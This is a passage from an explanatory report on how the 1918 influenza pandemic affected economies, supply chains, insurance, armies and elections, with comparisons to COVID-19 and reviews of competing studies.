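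### The dispute over economic costs

In the first draft of this study, posted in March 2020, Correia, Luck and Verner (2020) estimated that the pandemic had reduced manufacturing output by 18 percent. That figure came from comparing states with different death rates, so it measures damage from the disease, not from closures. In the April 2020 draft, they also reported that acting ten days earlier had raised a city's manufacturing employment by about 5 percent after the pandemic, so the measures appeared to have helped the economy as well as saving lives.

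Lilley, Lilley and Rinaldi objected in *Public Health Interventions and Economic Growth* (2020) that the cities with strict measures had already been growing faster. Many were young western cities, such as Los Angeles and Seattle, which could have gained factory jobs whatever they did about influenza. Once Lilley and colleagues allowed for earlier growth, the estimated effect of the measures became "a noisy zero".

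In *Response to Lilley, Lilley, and Rinaldi (2020)*, Correia and colleagues argued that the critics had used unreliable population figures for 1917. The Census Bureau had estimated those figures by assuming that each city kept growing as it had between 1900 and 1910, which gave Spokane over 50 percent more people than the census found in either 1910 or 1920. Correia and colleagues also pointed out that manufacturing employment had not grown faster in strict cities between 1909 and 1914.

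This weakens the critics' claim about growth just before the pandemic. But the strict cities had grown faster between 1899 and 1909, as Correia and colleagues acknowledged, and no manufacturing census took place between 1914 and 1919. The positive effect could therefore still reflect differences in growth during the war. Correia and colleagues called their evidence "indicative, not conclusive". Colvin and McLaughlin (2020) criticised both sides for relying on fragile population estimates.

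The claims became more modest with each version. The June 2020 draft described the evidence for better economic results as "suggestive". The version published in December 2022 dropped the 18 percent estimate and concluded that measures had not made the downturn worse.

The published version uses two kinds of economic evidence. The first is an index of business conditions in 27 cities, scored from 0 to 100 and based on a trade journal's one-word descriptions. Between September 1918 and February 1919, the index fell by 41 points in the fast and strict cities and by 52 points in the others. After adjustment for other differences, the fast and strict cities did 5 points worse, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 15 points worse to 5 points better. The second is manufacturing employment, which in 1919 was an estimated 10 percent higher in the fast and strict cities, with a 95 percent interval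 from 1 percent lower to 20 percent higher. These results make a large loss of factory jobs unlikely, but they do not rule out a moderate loss of trade during the closures and provide little evidence about people who worked in theatres or saloons.

Closures cost little partly because many customers were already staying away. Theatre owners in San Francisco supported closure after takings had fallen sharply, in one case by 40 percent. In Salt Lake City, however, a trade union reported that the closing order had put 1,000 people out of work for nine weeks, including 300 musicians. The costs could be severe for a small group even if they hardly affected the city's total output. Velde found only a brief recession in weekly data, and also found that measures reduced deaths at little economic cost because fewer infections meant fewer absent workers.

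### Quarantine of islands and small communities

Places that could control entry had a chance to avoid the virus altogether. Australia's maritime quarantine kept it out during the deadly autumn of 1918. Barro reports that the country eventually lost 0.3 percent of its population, compared with 0.7 percent in New Zealand and 3.4 percent in South Africa. At the 0.6 percent death rate of non-Māori New Zealanders, about 15,000 more of Australia's roughly five million people would have died.

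The quarantine reduced deaths as well as delaying them until 1919, possibly because the virus had become less deadly by then. American Samoa's quarantine was even more successful and spared it the heavy losses of Western Samoa.

The cost in trade is harder to establish, and Barro's study does not cover it. Quarantine can delay goods without stopping trade. If a ship on a 12-week round trip must wait an extra week in port, it makes about 8 percent fewer voyages a year. That loss is modest for wool or metal, but serious for fresh food or when war has left few ships. A complete ban on landings would cost much more, especially for a small island that depends on imports. The cost continues for as long as the virus circulates elsewhere, because the islanders remain susceptible.

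Some communities on the American mainland isolated themselves too. The University of Michigan Center for the History of Medicine (2015) studied seven, including the mountain town of Gunnison in Colorado and a naval training station on Yerba Buena Island in San Francisco Bay. Each had at most one influenza death while its measures were in force. But the researchers chose these communities because they had so few cases and deaths, so their success does not show how often such attempts failed. *Nonpharmaceutical Influenza Mitigation Strategies, US Communities, 1918–1920 Pandemic* (Markel, Stern and colleagues, 2006) therefore calls the attempts only "potentially successful". A large city that needed daily deliveries and commuters could hardly have isolated itself in this way.

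### Months of closure in a service economy

The economic results from 1918 apply to short and limited closures. Cities usually closed schools and banned public gatherings at the same time, for about four weeks and at most ten. Factories and most shops stayed open, though some had to change their hours. A four-week closure of businesses that produce 3 percent of a city's output reduces its annual output by about 0.2 percent. A six-month closure of businesses that produce 20 percent reduces it by 10 percent. Both figures leave out any work done from home, sales made later and losses that would have occurred without closures.

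Far more people work in services now than in 1918, and many of those jobs require personal contact. But many office workers can work from home, as the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes in its summary of Correia and colleagues' study. School closures would probably cost more today because more mothers have paid jobs.

In 1918, no effective vaccine was on the way, so a person who avoided infection in October could still catch influenza and die in January. Today, if a matched vaccine arrived within months, it could protect people who had avoided infection until then, and long closures would save many more lives than they could have in 1918.

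## How a severe pandemic disrupts trade, supplies and finance

Ports, railways and most factories stayed open in 1918, and few governments would choose to close them in a pandemic today. Supplies could still fail if too many of the people who produce and move them were ill, afraid or stuck behind a closed border. In 2005, the American epidemiologist Michael Osterholm warned that a severe influenza pandemic would bring world trade to a halt. COVID-19 caused serious shortages of some goods, but trade soon recovered. Predictions that influenza would do more damage depend heavily on assumptions about how many healthy people would stay at home.

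### How absence interrupts supplies

Illness alone keeps fairly few people from work at any one time. NISAC's *National Population, Economic, and Infrastructure Impacts of Pandemic Influenza with Strategic Recommendations* (2007), a US government study, simulated the spread of a virus like that of 1918. Absence from work peaked at about 6 percent when people stayed home only because they or their relatives were ill, and at 28 percent when many healthy people also stayed away out of fear.

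American officials advise employers to plan for an even higher figure, with up to 40 percent of staff absent for up to two weeks, according to the Department of Homeland Security's note *Pandemic Impacts to Lifeline Critical Infrastructure* (2015). Surveys suggest that 40 to 50 percent of health workers and emergency responders might not report for work, but researchers who reviewed those surveys found no consistent historical precedent for so much absence.

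The damage also depends on which workers are missing. In an official survey of American industries, only 4 percent of workers in food, agriculture and commercial premises counted as essential to continued operation. The share was 41 percent in water supply and 57 percent in health care and emergency services. Hospitals would also have far more patients just as their staff fell ill. NISAC estimated that, without government measures, American hospitals would be full within 7 to 10 weeks and turn away 3 to 4 million people.

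When workers cannot stand in for each other, 30 percent absence can stop far more than 30 percent of output. Suppose a region has ten power stations, each needing four operators on shift, and each operator is licensed for only one station. If 30 percent of operators are absent at random, the chance that all four turn up at a given station is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent. On average, only two or three stations can run, and output falls by 76 percent. If operators could move between stations, the 28 who turned up could run seven of them, and output would fall by 30 percent. If they could not move but each station had one spare operator, output would fall by 47 percent on average.

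Under just-in-time supply, firms keep small stocks and rely on frequent deliveries. This saves money but leaves little time to find another supplier. If deliveries stop and a hospital uses masks twice as fast as usual, a week's supply lasts three and a half days.

Closed borders can delay goods even when governments mean to stop only people, because ships and aircraft need crews who can land, change over and go home. In late 2020, about 400,000 seafarers were stuck on board after their contracts had ended.

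Governments that fear running short may also ban exports of medicines or food. A ban keeps more of the product at home for a while, but it leaves less for importers, which pushes up prices and gives other governments a reason to impose their own bans. In a pandemic, hospitals everywhere want the same masks, drugs and ventilators within a few months, so countries are less able to help each other than after an earthquake. Small buyers do worst, and DHS notes that ambulance services often struggle to get scarce supplies because they buy little and have weaker ties with suppliers.

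### Osterholm's warning and the record of COVID-19

When many experts feared that H5N1 bird flu would start a pandemic, Osterholm, who directed an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, expected governments to cut or prohibit foreign travel and trade to keep the virus out. After that, "the global economy would come to a halt", as quoted in CIDRAP's *Osterholm says world isn't ready for flu pandemic*. Osterholm also warned of shortages of ventilators, antiviral drugs and food. CIDRAP's *Foreign Affairs focuses on pandemic threat* (2005), from the centre's own news service, describes a special section on the threat in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. In an essay in the journal, which the Star Tribune quoted during the COVID-19 pandemic, Osterholm called a collapse of world trade the first real test of the modern global delivery system.

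In April 2020, the World Trade Organization (WTO, 2020) counted 80 countries and customs territories that had banned or limited exports because of COVID-19. Most of the restrictions covered medical goods, but some covered food and toilet paper, according to DevelopmentAid's *WTO report finds growing number of export restrictions in response to COVID-19*. Only three WTO members had formally reported restrictions on food.

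Many governments did not report their export restrictions, which made it harder for importers to know where they could still buy. Of the 72 WTO members that imposed restrictions, 39 had notified the organisation, or just over half. SABC News' *WTO report says 80 countries limiting exports of face masks, other goods* gives the number that had notified as 13, which is misleading because that figure counts the European Union as one member, while the 72 counts its countries separately.

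Santana (2020), in *Things you didn't know about export restrictions of medical products & COVID-19*, describes a shock that hit demand, supply and transport at the same time. By comparison, the food export restrictions of 2007–2012 were a series of local events. Eleven countries introduced 251 measures, mostly on rice and wheat, and importers could still buy from other suppliers.

Trade in goods nevertheless recovered quickly. The volume of goods traded fell by about 5 percent in 2020 and grew by almost 10 percent in 2021, according to the WTO. In April 2020, its economists had expected a fall of 13 to 32 percent for that year. Governments mostly kept freight moving while they stopped travellers, and people who could no longer spend money on restaurants and holidays bought more goods.

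That extra buying caused much of the later congestion. In late 2021, about 100 container ships were waiting off Los Angeles and Long Beach, largely because Americans had ordered more imports than ports, lorries and warehouses could handle. Staff absences and quarantines lengthened the delays, but the queue is poor evidence that a pandemic stops trade, since the ports were handling unusually large volumes.

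Shortages were worst for goods whose demand rose many times over. Hospitals in many countries ran short of disposable respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out small particles. Drug supplies were also strained. Kelley and Osterholm (2008), in *Pandemic Influenza, Electricity, and the Coal Supply Chain*, had warned that American hospitals obtained most of their critical medicines from abroad, particularly China and India. In March 2020, India restricted exports of 26 drug ingredients and medicines, including paracetamol, but lifted most of these limits a month later.

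Osterholm was therefore right about the scramble for medical supplies and the rush to restrict exports, but wrong about trade as a whole, at least for a pandemic like COVID-19. In Foreign Affairs' *Coronavirus* (2020), he and Mark Olshaker wrote that the disease had brought Americans' way of life to a "screeching halt" within weeks. That fairly described schools, restaurants and air travel, but not goods trade.

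COVID-19 is an imperfect test of the warning because it mainly killed older people. About three quarters of Americans who died of it were 65 or over, whereas people under 65 accounted for almost all the excess deaths in 1918. A virus that often killed dockers and lorry drivers in their twenties would remove more workers and probably frighten many more. In 2020, office staff could also keep banks, insurers and shipping agencies running from home. Remote work would help in an influenza pandemic too, but ports would still need workers on site to unload ships.

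Influenza spreads so quickly that absence from work could rise faster than it did during COVID-19 and peak in more places at once. But each local outbreak would probably end within weeks, while governments kept some COVID-19 restrictions for two years or more.

### Railways, ports and food under high absence

The NISAC study estimated how well American infrastructure would work at three levels of worker absence. The table shows results for 18 large rail yards, the port of Los Angeles and a regional milk supply.

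| Peak absence | Rail yards | Port of Los Angeles | Milk in shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6% | Capacity down 3%, most shipments 1–3 days late | Most terminals cope | At most 3% of demand unmet |
| 14% | Capacity down 10%, all 18 yards overloaded | Most terminals cope | No estimate |
| 28% | Demand 60–70% above capacity | Time in port up 40–50%, one terminal overwhelmed | Availability down almost 50% |

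A 10 percent loss of capacity overloads the rail yards because many were already working near capacity. Suppose a yard can sort 100 wagons a day and 95 arrive. If its capacity falls to 90, five more wagons are left waiting each day, and the backlog reaches 210 after six weeks. Once all the staff return, the yard can clear only five extra wagons a day, so catching up takes another six weeks. NISAC estimated that the backlog could last six months or more at 14 percent absence. At 28 percent, the disruption would be worse but shorter, because the workers would be away for less time.

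These estimates assume that factories and mines keep sending as much freight as usual. If factories and mines were short of workers too, fewer wagons would arrive and the queues would be shorter. The rail results are therefore a reasonable warning about yards with little spare capacity, but they probably overstate the delay.

NISAC found that the processed food industry could withstand 10 percent worker absence for seven weeks. At 40 percent absence, which NISAC described as more than double its expected worst case for the food industry, shortages appeared in some shops within a few weeks. Supplies returned to normal within two weeks of the workers' return. NISAC assumed in its model that 40 percent absence would close 40 percent of firms. Actual firms would vary: a bakery missing 40 percent of its staff might keep going by making fewer kinds of bread, while another might close after losing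 three key people. NISAC acknowledged that it lacked data on how firms respond to absence and recommended more research.

Huff, Beyeler and colleagues (2015), in *How resilient is the United States' food system to pandemics?*, concluded from a computer model that losing more than 25 percent of labour could cause widespread food shortages. Their study is not fully independent of NISAC's work, because Walter Beyeler contributed to both. In a passage reproduced by Ohio State University, they also credit NISAC with finding that a 25 percent loss of labour would cut food production by 49 percent. But NISAC's 2007 report gives a fall of almost 50 percent only for milk in shops, and the researchers called the assumptions behind that figure "notional estimates".

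During the COVID-19 pandemic, meat was the most vulnerable part of the food supply because a few large plants process much of it, with workers standing close together. In late April and May 2020, American beef and pork packers produced 40 percent less than a year earlier because outbreaks had closed or slowed their plants, according to *Farmer and farm worker illnesses and deaths from COVID-19*. Yet *An agent-based model of COVID-19 in the food industry* reports that the combined value of meat, eggs and milk produced in 2020 was only 9 percent below earlier forecasts. Farmers threw away more milk than usual because restaurants and other large buyers had closed.

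Most empty shelves filled again quickly. INFORMS (2020), a society of operations researchers, attributed the early shortages partly to panic buying and noted that shops usually had substitutes. Firms met the extra demand from safety stocks. *America stress-tested its food system, and it mostly held* (ASU News, 2026) reports research finding that the American food system largely coped with the disruptions of 2018–2022. But *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) puts labour shortages on American farms at only 1.9 percent. The American record therefore cannot show what would happen if a quarter of all food workers stayed at home.

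Mulhall and colleagues report that during the West African Ebola epidemic, rice yields fell by 12 percent in Liberia and by up to 25 percent in the worst-hit districts, mainly because people were afraid of infection. Ebola killed a much larger share of patients than the 1918 influenza did, and Liberian farming relied more on manual labour than American farming does. But the epidemic shows that people may stop essential work even when few of them are ill.

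Better protection could persuade more people to come to work. Mulhall and colleagues estimate that vital American workers would need 33 million reusable respirators in an extreme pandemic, while stockpiles hold about 1.5 million. Both figures are uncertain, and estimates of the number of vital workers range from 14 to 48 million. They also consider a virus as contagious as measles, which spreads far more easily than any known pandemic influenza. The same shortage would be less dangerous in an influenza pandemic, because simpler masks would adequately protect more workers.

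### Electricity and coal

NISAC concluded that the power grid would probably keep working even with 28 percent of workers absent. It assumed that large coal-fired stations would close once more than 35 percent of their staff were absent, and nuclear stations once more than 50 percent were. After allowing for 12-hour shifts, it found 21 generating units at risk, and the remaining stations could make up for them in almost every region. Rolling power cuts became necessary only if one absent operator was enough to shut a station, as in the example of the ten power stations. The conclusion depends on the closure thresholds, which NISAC chose and did not test.

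Kelley and Osterholm argued that a pandemic could also threaten the grid in much of the United States by interrupting coal supplies to power stations. About two thirds of American coal travelled at least partly by rail, and NISAC's own results suggest that rail yards would fail long before power stations ran out of operators. In October 1918, influenza among miners reduced shipments of anthracite, a hard coal used for heating, by about a sixth. In 2005, after trouble on the railways from the coalfields of Wyoming and Montana, one of the country's largest coal-fired stations was down to two days' supply.

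Large coal stocks make a national shortage much less likely. In autumn 2021, American stocks were at their lowest since 1978 but would still have lasted 82 to 88 days, according to FreightWaves' *Utilities*. If deliveries halved, an 85-day stock would last 170 days, much longer than a typical local outbreak. Stocks vary between power stations, so some could run out earlier. Kelley and Osterholm conceded that nobody had a meaningful model of how a pandemic would disrupt modern supply chains, so they identified a weak point but did not show how likely it is to fail.

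The United States has since become less dependent on coal. Natural gas needs fewer workers, because one operator can monitor many wells or pumping stations. DHS considers a severe storm during a pandemic the greatest danger. Utilities normally lend each other repair crews after storms, but those crews might be ill or needed at home.

### Payments and insurance

Banks depend less than ports on people working side by side, but they rely on payments from each other. At the time of NISAC's study, Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system, moved about $2 trillion a day with at most $50 billion available at any moment, so each dollar had to change hands about 40 times a day. If staff shortages made some banks pay late, others might hold back their own payments until the money arrived. Banks held back payments in this way after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Federal Reserve lent them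 about $45 billion to keep payments moving. A central bank can do the same in a pandemic if its own staff and computer systems are working.

Life insurers face a more direct loss. American insurers' death benefit payments rose by about 41 percent in 1918 and 15 percent in 2020, according to the American Council of Life Insurers. In 1918 the industry met its claims from reserves and current income, and some companies cut dividends to policyholders. The claims were easier to meet because the pandemic killed only about 0.5 percent of the United States population and many policies were small.

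A worse pandemic could multiply life insurance claims while leaving them far below the total sum insured. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 adults for $100,000 each, and 400 of them die in a normal year. It pays $40 million. If a pandemic kills another 1 percent, it pays $140 million, which is 3.5 times as much but only 1.4 percent of the $10 billion it has insured. Whether the insurer survives depends on its capital and on whether it must sell shares and bonds after their prices have fallen.

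Insurers' losses also depend on the ages of the victims. Insurers that pay pensions and annuities save money when old people die, which offsets some of their life insurance claims. A pandemic that mainly killed young adults would bring large claims and little of these savings. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, normally reduce their risk by covering many countries. This works for hurricanes and earthquakes, but much less well for a pandemic that raises claims everywhere in the same year.

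Firms that lose business may recover little from insurance. Standard business interruption policies usually require physical damage, such as a fire, and many exclude epidemics. These limits protect insurers but leave firms, workers and governments with most of the cost.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017, the World Bank tried to pass some of the cost of epidemics in poor countries to private investors. It sold $320 million of bonds that paid premiums of 6.9 or 11.5 percent a year, depending on the risk, according to Bloomberg's *Do Pandemic Bonds Work?*. If an outbreak met certain conditions, investors would lose some or all of their money and the Bank would send it to affected countries. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020) reports that the Bank also arranged $105 million of similar cover with reinsurers. Germany,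 Japan and Australia helped pay for the scheme, and some of their money went into a separate cash fund for outbreaks that did not meet the conditions.

Critics objected mainly to the delay. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, said the design "waits for people to die". The bonds paid only after an outbreak caused a set number of cases and deaths and spread to several countries, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in Covid-19 response* (2020). They paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which stayed almost entirely within one country. COVID-19 did not meet the conditions until mid-April 2020, and poor countries waited until mid-May for the money. Investors had received almost $100 million in interest by the end of February, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument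 after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020).

The cover was also expensive. At 11.5 percent a year, the premiums add up to the full value of the cover in less than nine years, and at 6.9 percent in less than 15. Unless large payouts came more often than that, donors could have provided more money by saving the premiums. Even a full payout of $425 million would have given a billion people less than 50 cents each.

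Euromoney's *Coronavirus* defended the World Bank's pandemic bonds as a form of insurance, which normally pays only under strict conditions. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* argued for improving the design, since similar bonds had worked well for earthquakes in Mexico and Peru. But instruments measure an earthquake within minutes, while counting influenza cases requires clinics and laboratories that the poorest countries often lack. A delay also does more harm in an epidemic, because the number of new infections can grow several hundredfold in a month. A fund that officials could use at the first credible warning would avoid much of this delay, although they would sometimes spend money on outbreaks that would have ended without help.

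## What influenza did to armies, governments and elections

A pandemic can make soldiers and officials ill, discredit a country's rulers, and turn voters against the party in power. There are examples of all three from 1918–1920. The evidence that influenza contributed to the fall of the German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies is weaker than the timing suggests. Both fell in the autumn of 1918, as the deadliest wave spread through Europe, but both had also just lost a war.

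### Sickness in the armies

1914-1918-Online's *Influenza Pandemic* (2014) calls influenza a disease of crowds, and the disease spread quickly through the armies of 1918. According to the historian Carol Byerly, the American army had more than a million cases, about a quarter of its men. In late September the army cancelled the October draft, which would have brought another 142,000 men into infected camps. The second wave struck American troops in France during the Meuse–Argonne offensive, their largest battle of the war, but they kept attacking until the Armistice.

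The political scientist Andrew Price-Smith argued in *Contagion and Chaos* (2009) that influenza helped shift the balance of power towards the Allies. In his account, the virus reached the Central Powers first and caused more illness and death in Germany and Austria than in Britain and France. Erich Ludendorff, who directed German strategy, complained in his memoirs that influenza had weakened his troops.

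The dates do not fit this argument well. Germany began its offensive in the west on 21 March, and the first and largest attack had stalled by early April. Influenza started to spread through Germany only in mid-June and peaked in early July, about three weeks later than among Allied troops, according to *The Political Effects of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic in Weimar Germany* (Bauernschuster, Blum and colleagues, 2024). In the British Grand Fleet, more than 10,000 sailors had already reported sick in May.

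Influenza could still have weakened the last German attack, on 15 July. A common estimate is that half a million German soldiers fell ill in June and July. If each missed a week, about 57,000 were absent on an average day, or less than 2 percent of the roughly 3.5 million men in the west. Some divisions had a far larger share of their men sick at the peak, but most of the sick soon returned. Meanwhile, Germany had lost well over half a million men killed, wounded or captured in the offensives, and about 10,000 American troops were landing in France each day.

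It is also unclear whether Germany had a higher death rate than its enemies. Bauernschuster and colleagues collected estimates for Germany that range from 3.8 to 7.2 deaths per 1,000 people. Johnson and Mueller's figure for England and Wales comes to about 6 per 1,000, and Italy, which fought on the Allied side, lost around 10 per 1,000.

The second wave peaked in Germany between mid-October and mid-November. By then the high command had already sought a way out of the war, with Ludendorff telling the government on 29 September to seek an armistice. The revolution coincided with the peak, but the sailors who began it were refusing to sail into a last battle with the British fleet, and the workers and soldiers who joined them wanted peace and food. Hundreds of thousands of workers had gone on strike in Germany and Austria in January 1918, months before the first wave.

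The effects of influenza are hard to separate from those of these other hardships. The National Interest's *Coronavirus Is A Killer* notes that in Germany it coincided with hunger caused by the British blockade. Another article in 1914-1918-Online describes how typhus, malaria, dysentery and other infections had weakened armies throughout the war. Influenza probably made an exhausted German army somewhat weaker, but the defeat is easy to explain without it.

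### How well governments functioned

Several leaders caught influenza, including the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, in September 1918 and the German chancellor, Max of Baden, in October. Their governments carried on without them for a few days. Sick leave among lower-ranking staff badly disrupted German public services.

The German authorities made little attempt to limit the spread of influenza. Bauernschuster and colleagues report that the authorities rejected bans on meetings and religious services to avoid alarming people. The Imperial Health Council, an advisory body, opposed closing schools because mothers would have to stay home from work and children would miss a meal. It recommended hygiene instead, and the national government took two weeks to pass this advice on to the federal states. The weak response was at least partly a wartime choice, so it is poor evidence that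 the state had become unable to act.

The US federal government was also slow to respond. *Do Pandemics Shape Elections?* (Abad and Maurer, 2021) reports that President Woodrow Wilson never spoke publicly about the epidemic. Congress voted $1 million on 1 October to hire doctors and print advice, but the Surgeon General could only recommend closures. In Philadelphia, sanitation and public health services collapsed, while Chicago used its fire department to wash the streets every day. The mayor of Newark, New Jersey, declared on 21 October that the state's closing order no longer applied to the city. State officials objected but gave in five days later.

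The United States held national elections on 5 November 1918, in the middle of the second wave. The small Californian town of Ingot did not open its polls because too few healthy citizens were willing to run them, and one Nebraska county may have held no vote. Such cases seem to have been rare. Midterm turnout fell from 50.4 percent in 1914 to 39.9 percent in 1918, but it had been falling since 1894 and fell again in 1922.

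### Western Samoa, India and Egypt

Western Samoa, a German colony that New Zealand had occupied in 1914, is the clearest case of a government losing authority because of influenza. On 7 November 1918, officials let the steamer *Talune* land sick passengers at Apia, although it came from Auckland, where influenza was widespread. The administrator, Robert Logan, then did not take up an offer of medical help from American Samoa. Early in 1919, after more than a fifth of the population had died, Samoan leaders petitioned for American or direct British rule, though they later withdrew the petition. A New Zealand commission of inquiry found serious failings in the administration.

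The epidemic is less closely connected with the Mau, a mass movement of mostly peaceful resistance to New Zealand rule that took shape only in 1926–27. One of its leaders, the merchant Olaf Nelson, had lost several close relatives to influenza, and the memory of the epidemic surely added to distrust of New Zealand. But the Mau's immediate complaints were about a later administrator, George Richardson, who banished chiefs, took away their titles and interfered in the copra trade. Samoans had also organised against German rule in 1908, and American Samoa, which escaped the epidemic, had its own Mau movement against the US Navy from 1920. Such a movement could therefore arise without the epidemic, though the epidemic probably brought the one in Western Samoa more support.

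In India, influenza peaked in the autumn of 1918. Mass protests followed in the spring, when Mohandas Gandhi called for a national strike against the Rowlatt Act, which allowed the government to detain suspects without trial. On 13 April 1919, troops under British command killed hundreds of people at a gathering in Amritsar, and support for the nationalists grew. Influenza may already have helped the nationalist movement. With many doctors away at the war, Indian voluntary associations did much of the relief work, which could have discredited the government and given activists new contacts.

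The evidence that influenza strengthened Indian nationalism is mostly that the protests followed the epidemic. Indians also had grievances over high prices, wartime recruitment and the Rowlatt Act, and many Muslims feared for the future of the Ottoman caliphate. Regional death rates give the argument little support either. Bengal had a far lower death rate than the western provinces, yet it had been a centre of nationalist protest since 1905 and took a full part in Gandhi's non-cooperation campaign of 1920–22. Influenza may have increased anger in the places it hit hardest, but it does not explain why the movement became national.

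The evidence that influenza caused unrest is weaker still for Egypt. Influenza killed about 1 percent of Egyptians, mostly in late 1918. In March 1919, a revolt broke out after the British arrested Saad Zaghlul, a politician who wanted to take Egypt's demand for independence to the Paris peace conference. Villagers joined in and cut railway lines. During the war, the British army had taken their animals and grain and forced many men into a labour corps. Those seizures left people hungry and angry, so they could have increased both influenza deaths and support for the revolt. Even if the worst-hit districts had been the most rebellious, that would not show that influenza made them so.

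### American voters in 1918

Elections offer better evidence because researchers can compare many places with different death rates. Researchers usually look for retrospective voting, in which people reward or punish incumbents for what happened during their term. Such voting can be attentive, meaning that voters judge how well politicians responded, or blind, meaning that they punish politicians for events nobody could have controlled.

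The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels believe that voters often punish leaders blindly, for events outside their control. In their best-known example, Woodrow Wilson lost votes in New Jersey beach towns in 1916 after a series of shark attacks. In 2004 they looked for a similar effect of influenza in the 1918 elections, first across 16 states and then across 29 cities in those states. They found little or none, and thought the pandemic might be an exception to their theory. But with so few places to compare, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

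The theory's shark example is also in dispute. In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall examined every fatal shark attack in American history and county election results from 1872 to 2012, and found no systematic effect. The New Jersey result also became smaller and less certain when they changed how they calculated it. Achen and Bartels published a rebuttal.

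Abad and Maurer studied influenza with much more data, from about 950 counties. They compared counties within the same state and controlled for the previous election result, war casualties, wages, illiteracy, urbanisation and the Black share of the population. The table shows how the vote changed, in percentage points, with each additional 371 excess deaths per 100,000 people (one standard deviation).

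| Outcome | Basic estimate | Estimate using 1917 death rates |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the governor's party | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Vote for Democrats in Congress, 1918 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Vote for the Democratic presidential candidate, 1920 | +0.4 | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Turnout, 1918 | −0.7 | −0.2 (not significant) |

The second column addresses the possibility that something else, such as local closures, affected both deaths and votes. Abad and Maurer predicted each county's excess deaths from its 1917 death rate, because unhealthy places tended to suffer more in 1918. This works only if a county's earlier health was not related to its change in vote in some other way. That is doubtful if, for example, poorer counties were both less healthy and angrier about wartime prices. The congressional estimate in this column is also statistically weak (p = 0.085).

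The death figures cover all of 1918, including deaths after the 5 November election, so they are an imperfect measure of what voters had seen and could make the effect look smaller than it was. But the main finding, that voters punished incumbents a little where more people had died, seems believable.

The Republicans gained 4.1 points nationally and took control of Congress. The estimates imply that the Democrats lost 0.6 to 1.4 points because of influenza in a county with average excess mortality (385 per 100,000). Abad and Maurer concluded that the effect was too small to decide the elections, although it came close to deciding the governor's race in Maryland. Because their method compares counties, it would not detect a reaction that was equally strong everywhere, such as voters across the country blaming Wilson for the epidemic.

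However, there is little sign of such a national reaction. By mid-October influenza had more front-page headlines than the war, but the parties argued mainly about the war and about the government's decision to fix the price of wheat while letting cotton prices rise. Members of both parties supported the emergency health spending. Influenza mattered more in some state campaigns. In New York, the Democratic candidate for governor, Al Smith, accused Republican officials of banning gatherings to stop him speaking. Smith won, and the defeated Republican governor contested the result until January, partly because of polling problems linked to influenza.

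Politicians' fear of losing may also have hidden part of influenza's effect on elections. *Are Competitive Elections Good for Your Health?* (Walden and Zhukov, 2021) found that incumbents at greater risk of defeat in 1918 imposed more health measures, kept them in place longer and enforced them more strictly. The pattern was reversed under COVID-19. If the 1918 measures saved lives, fewer people died under the politicians whom voters were most likely to punish.

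### Influenza and the vote in Germany

The pandemic may have helped the Nazis. Blickle (2020), in *Pandemics Change Cities*, found that German cities with more influenza deaths in 1918–1920 spent less per head over the following decade, especially on services for the young. They also gave a larger share of their votes to extremist parties in 1932 and 1933. The link remained after Blickle controlled for city spending, wages, regional unemployment and population changes caused by the war.

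The gains went to the extreme right, while the Communists' share declined. Derysh (2020), in *The 1918 pandemic was linked to a rise in Nazi support*, quotes Blickle's suggestion that people blamed foreigners for a disease they believed had come from abroad. The association was stronger in regions where people had blamed Jews and other minorities for medieval plagues. Tuberculosis killed about as many Germans in 1918 but had no similar link with later votes, which makes general ill health a less likely explanation. Blickle was still "cautious about the interpretation" of these results because of the statistical difficulties.

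The Nazis' electoral rise came more than a decade after the pandemic. They won less than 3 percent of the national vote in 1928 and 37 percent in July 1932. Influenza cannot explain that rise by itself, since the pandemic's death toll was the same for both elections. At most, it made some cities more receptive to the Nazis when the Depression came. The economic causes are closer in time. In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues studied a thousand districts and a hundred cities in the elections of 1930–1933 and found more Nazi votes where spending cuts and tax increases had been harsher. *Financial crises and political radicalization* reports a similar surge in places more exposed to the bank at the centre of the 1931 banking crisis.

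Bauernschuster and colleagues reached a different result on influenza itself. They followed all 362 German constituencies through 14 elections from 1893 to 1933 and compared the change in votes after 1918 between places with higher and lower influenza mortality. This controls for lasting differences between constituencies, such as a long tradition of voting for the right. They estimated influenza deaths from excess mortality in 1918 after subtracting military deaths.

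Constituencies with more influenza deaths moved to the left. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of mortality added 2.1 percentage points to the left's share of the vote, mainly at the expense of the right. The change appeared in January 1919, in the first election after the second wave, and lasted until 1933. Before the war, constituencies with high and low influenza mortality had followed similar trends. Neither Communist nor antisemitic parties gained where influenza had been worse, and the parties that had won those seats before the war did not lose votes.

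The researchers argue that influenza made public health more important to voters, who turned to parties with a reputation for dealing with it. The Social Democrats had long helped run local health insurance funds, and the National Liberals had supported the social hygiene movement. Both parties gained votes in places with more influenza deaths, which fits this explanation, but there is no direct evidence of why people changed their votes.

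There is reason for caution about this study too, because before the war the left was weaker in the constituencies that later had more influenza deaths, and the gap halved after 1918. The left may have been catching up there for other reasons, such as the new voting system or the end of the monarchy. Bauernschuster and colleagues allowed for the shares of farm workers, Catholics and veterans, and for many other characteristics, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

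Data on causes of death in 180 cities also do not clearly show that influenza deaths affected votes for the left more than war deaths did. Deaths from respiratory disease in 1918 had a statistically significant link with those votes, while deaths from external causes, which include war deaths, did not. But when the researchers test each cause separately, the two estimates are the same size, and the estimate for external causes is only less precise.

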